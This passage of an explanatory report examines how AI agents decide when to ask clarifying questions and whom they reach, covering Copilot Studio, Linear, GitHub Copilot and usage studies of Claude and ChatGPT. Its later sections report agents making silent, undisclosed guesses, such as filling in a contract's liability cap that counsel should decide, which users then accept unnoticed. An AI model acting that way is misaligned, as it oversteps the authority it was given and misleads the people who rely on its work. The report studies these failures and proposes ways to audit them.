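The designer can list several recipients, but the workflow uses only the first reply. In its announcement of the feature, Microsoft presents this as a way to get more coverage. This works well if counsel and the deputy can both set the cap. But if the designer also lists the sales representative, the representative may answer first with last year's figure, and counsel's correction an hour later will have no effect. When several people must all agree, a designer can use the separate multistage approval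 listed in Microsoft's *Human in the loop*.

Requests can't go to people outside the organisation's own Microsoft account, which rules out the supplier and any outside law firm. Microsoft's instructions don't mention a reminder or a deadline. In Power Automate, a related Microsoft product, a workflow can run for at most 30 days, and Jones (2026) notes that an approval still pending at that point times out. Companies that need to act sooner on an unanswered request can add their own step, and a tutorial from Adam the Automator shows how to build a workflow that escalates when nobody answers.

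Copilot Studio has a second feature in which the model decides when to ask. It is for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and it was still a preview when Microsoft documented it. If a required value is missing or a request has two plausible readings, the agent can email a reviewer. If nobody replies, the run stays paused until the deadline in the email and then stops. The settings include a list of reviewers, but Microsoft says only the person who created the tool receives the requests, with one exception for agents that use someone's own login. A developer could therefore receive a question about payment terms that the finance lead should answer.

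Microsoft warns that the model may fail to ask when it should, or ask when it does not need to. It reports that the feature generally works as expected in its evaluations, but gives no figures. It advises customers not to rely on these questions as a safeguard, and to use other means to limit what the agent can do.

### Agents in issue trackers

An issue tracker already stores much of what a ticket needs, including a description, a responsible person, a status and a discussion. Linear, a tracker that many software teams use, lets people delegate an issue to an agent. A person remains the assignee and is responsible for the result. The agent can post a question in the issue and mark its work as waiting for input. Anyone following the issue can then see what is holding it up, and the issue stays open if nobody answers.

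On GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, people can assign an issue to the company's Copilot agent. The agent works in the background and then opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it becomes part of the program. This design favors finishing a draft and correcting it later. When GitHub launched the agent in 2025, it did not read comments that people added to the issue after assigning it, so anyone who later remembered a missing requirement had to put it in the pull request.

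In both trackers, a person remains responsible for the whole task, but that person isn't necessarily responsible for each piece of missing information. If the company allowed it, an agent working on the packaging contract could open a second issue for the liability cap, assign it to counsel and link it to the first. The agent would still have to know whom to assign the second issue to.

| System | What decides to ask | Who can receive the question | If nobody replies |
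|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The model | The user, unless a developer forwards it | The agent waits by default |
| Model Context Protocol | The outside tool | The user of the application | The software has to set a limit |
| Copilot Studio, request for information | The workflow's designer | Named people in the organisation | Designers can add their own escalation |
| Copilot Studio, computer use | The model | Usually the person who created the tool | The run stops at a deadline |
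| Linear | The model | People following the issue | The issue stays open |

### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* favours making an assumption and flagging it when the matter is small, and treats sending an email as a side effect that the model must control. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

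Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Because stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Claude should look for a way to ask someone, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions. The contract agent takes much the same approach with its tickets.

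The constitution allows for divided authority. One user might be in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources, and Claude should follow each only in their own area. The business that deploys Claude is expected to explain who has which authority. That is sensible, but a model trained on these principles still can't route a question correctly in a company that hasn't written its rules down.

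These documents are evidence of what developers are aiming for, and the models often fall short, as they did on HiL-Bench.

### How often Claude Code asks and users interrupt

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy is the best published evidence on how agents ask questions in everyday use. The company used Claude to classify Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, so that no one had to read users' conversations. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

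The written results give the share of turns that users interrupted, but not the share in which Claude Code asked a question. A turn is the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

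The next table shows the most common reasons for stops and interruptions, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
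| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of Claude's reasons for stopping involve something a person has to supply, though only 13% of the stops were about a vague request. Requests for access are the most likely to need someone other than the user, since an administrator often controls access.

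The largest group of interruptions includes cases where Claude lacked context that the user had and missed the gap. If that group makes up 32% of interruptions for both new and experienced users, users interrupted for this reason in roughly 2–3% of turns. This is a poor estimate of how often Claude misses a gap, because some of those interruptions corrected ordinary mistakes, and the figure excludes gaps that the user noticed only after the turn ended or never noticed.

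Anthropic sees the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, which encourages questions before work starts, may affect the results. Harder tasks probably also contain more gaps in information. If they contained three times as many gaps, an agent that asked twice as often would be asking about a smaller share of them.

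These results come mainly from people who were at their computers. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was often still watching when a question appeared. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. As agents work alone for longer, more of their questions will reach users who have moved on to something else.

### Vague requests in ordinary conversations

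*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude on its chat website, excluding Claude Code, from two weeks in April and May 2026. As in Anthropic's study, a language model classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only grouped results.

They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user's request left something out and the model misinterpreted it. In another 18.8%, the vague request alone caused the friction. The rest came mostly from the model's limitations and false statements. Multiplying these shares suggests that vague requests contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations, and that in about 21% the model added to the friction by misreading the request.

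Requests were often vague. On a precision scale from 1 to 6, the most common score was 2, which means a general direction without much detail. Average scores were about 21% higher for high-stakes tasks than for trivial ones. People also exchanged nearly twice as many messages on high-stakes tasks, so some of the missing detail may have come out during the conversation.

However, a developer can't use these figures to determine how often the model should have asked a question. Shao and colleagues count clarification loops as friction, so a necessary question could add to the total. They also separate friction that led to clarification or learning from friction that only caused confusion or delay. When people responded by directly correcting a misunderstanding or supplying more information, the outcome was productive in 61.8% of cases. Only rewording the request worked less well.

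The classifications are also uncertain. The researchers tested each one by hand on only ten conversations from another collection. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised its instructions until the labels matched every time on the same samples. This doesn't show that the final instructions work equally well on a quarter of a million other conversations.

### The guesses that nobody noticed

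A usage log can show that an agent asked a question, a user interrupted it, or someone complained, but it can't easily show an undisclosed guess that the user accepted. If the agent enters £250,000 in the liability clause and the purchasing manager thanks it and closes the conversation, the log looks the same as it would if counsel had approved the figure.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models review 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common type, ChatGPT gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant to ask, and neither side noticed.

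This silence is partly explained by the 63% of conversations in which the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object within the conversation. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures still showed no overt sign, which is enough to make complaints a poor measure of how often a model guesses wrongly.

The models in those conversations are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the opening messages to newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made silent assumptions in 10.0% of its responses, down from 15.8% for the original models. In 21.7%, it went ahead without asking about something it could have clarified, down from 39.5%. Failures of all kinds fell from 41.7% to under 10%, so Sonnet usually did no obvious harm when it went ahead without asking.

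Most of the remaining failures were also invisible, but this part of the study shows little about users because none were there to react to the new responses. The language models that reviewed the responses also had only the conversation to go on. They could detect an assumption about something the user had left vague, but not that a company's rules reserve a decision for counsel, so a guess that broke such a rule would probably look like a helpful answer.

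To find these guesses, a company has to check finished work against something outside the conversation. It could take a sample of contracts and trace every figure to a source, such as the request, a document or a recorded answer from an owner. Any figure without a source is probably a guess. The check would be quicker if the agent quoted its source for each value as it worked, as Vera Zúñiga's system does for medical notes. The owners should do some of the checking themselves, because only they can say whether a sourced figure needed their approval.

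### No published results for routed questions

No company appears to have published results on how often a deployed agent sends its questions to the right people. Anthropic's study covers questions to the person using the agent. Microsoft describes how to name a reviewer but doesn't report how reviewers respond. Meta's experiment measured the effect of naming a person, but the requests were for code reviews, and a prediction system chose the names.

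Companies that use these products could already collect much of the data. Copilot Studio can keep reviewers' replies in a company's audit logs, and an issue tracker records who received each question and when they answered. If each ticket also recorded whether the recipient confirmed that the decision was theirs, the company could measure routing accuracy. Recording whether the answer changed the work would show how many of the questions were worth asking.
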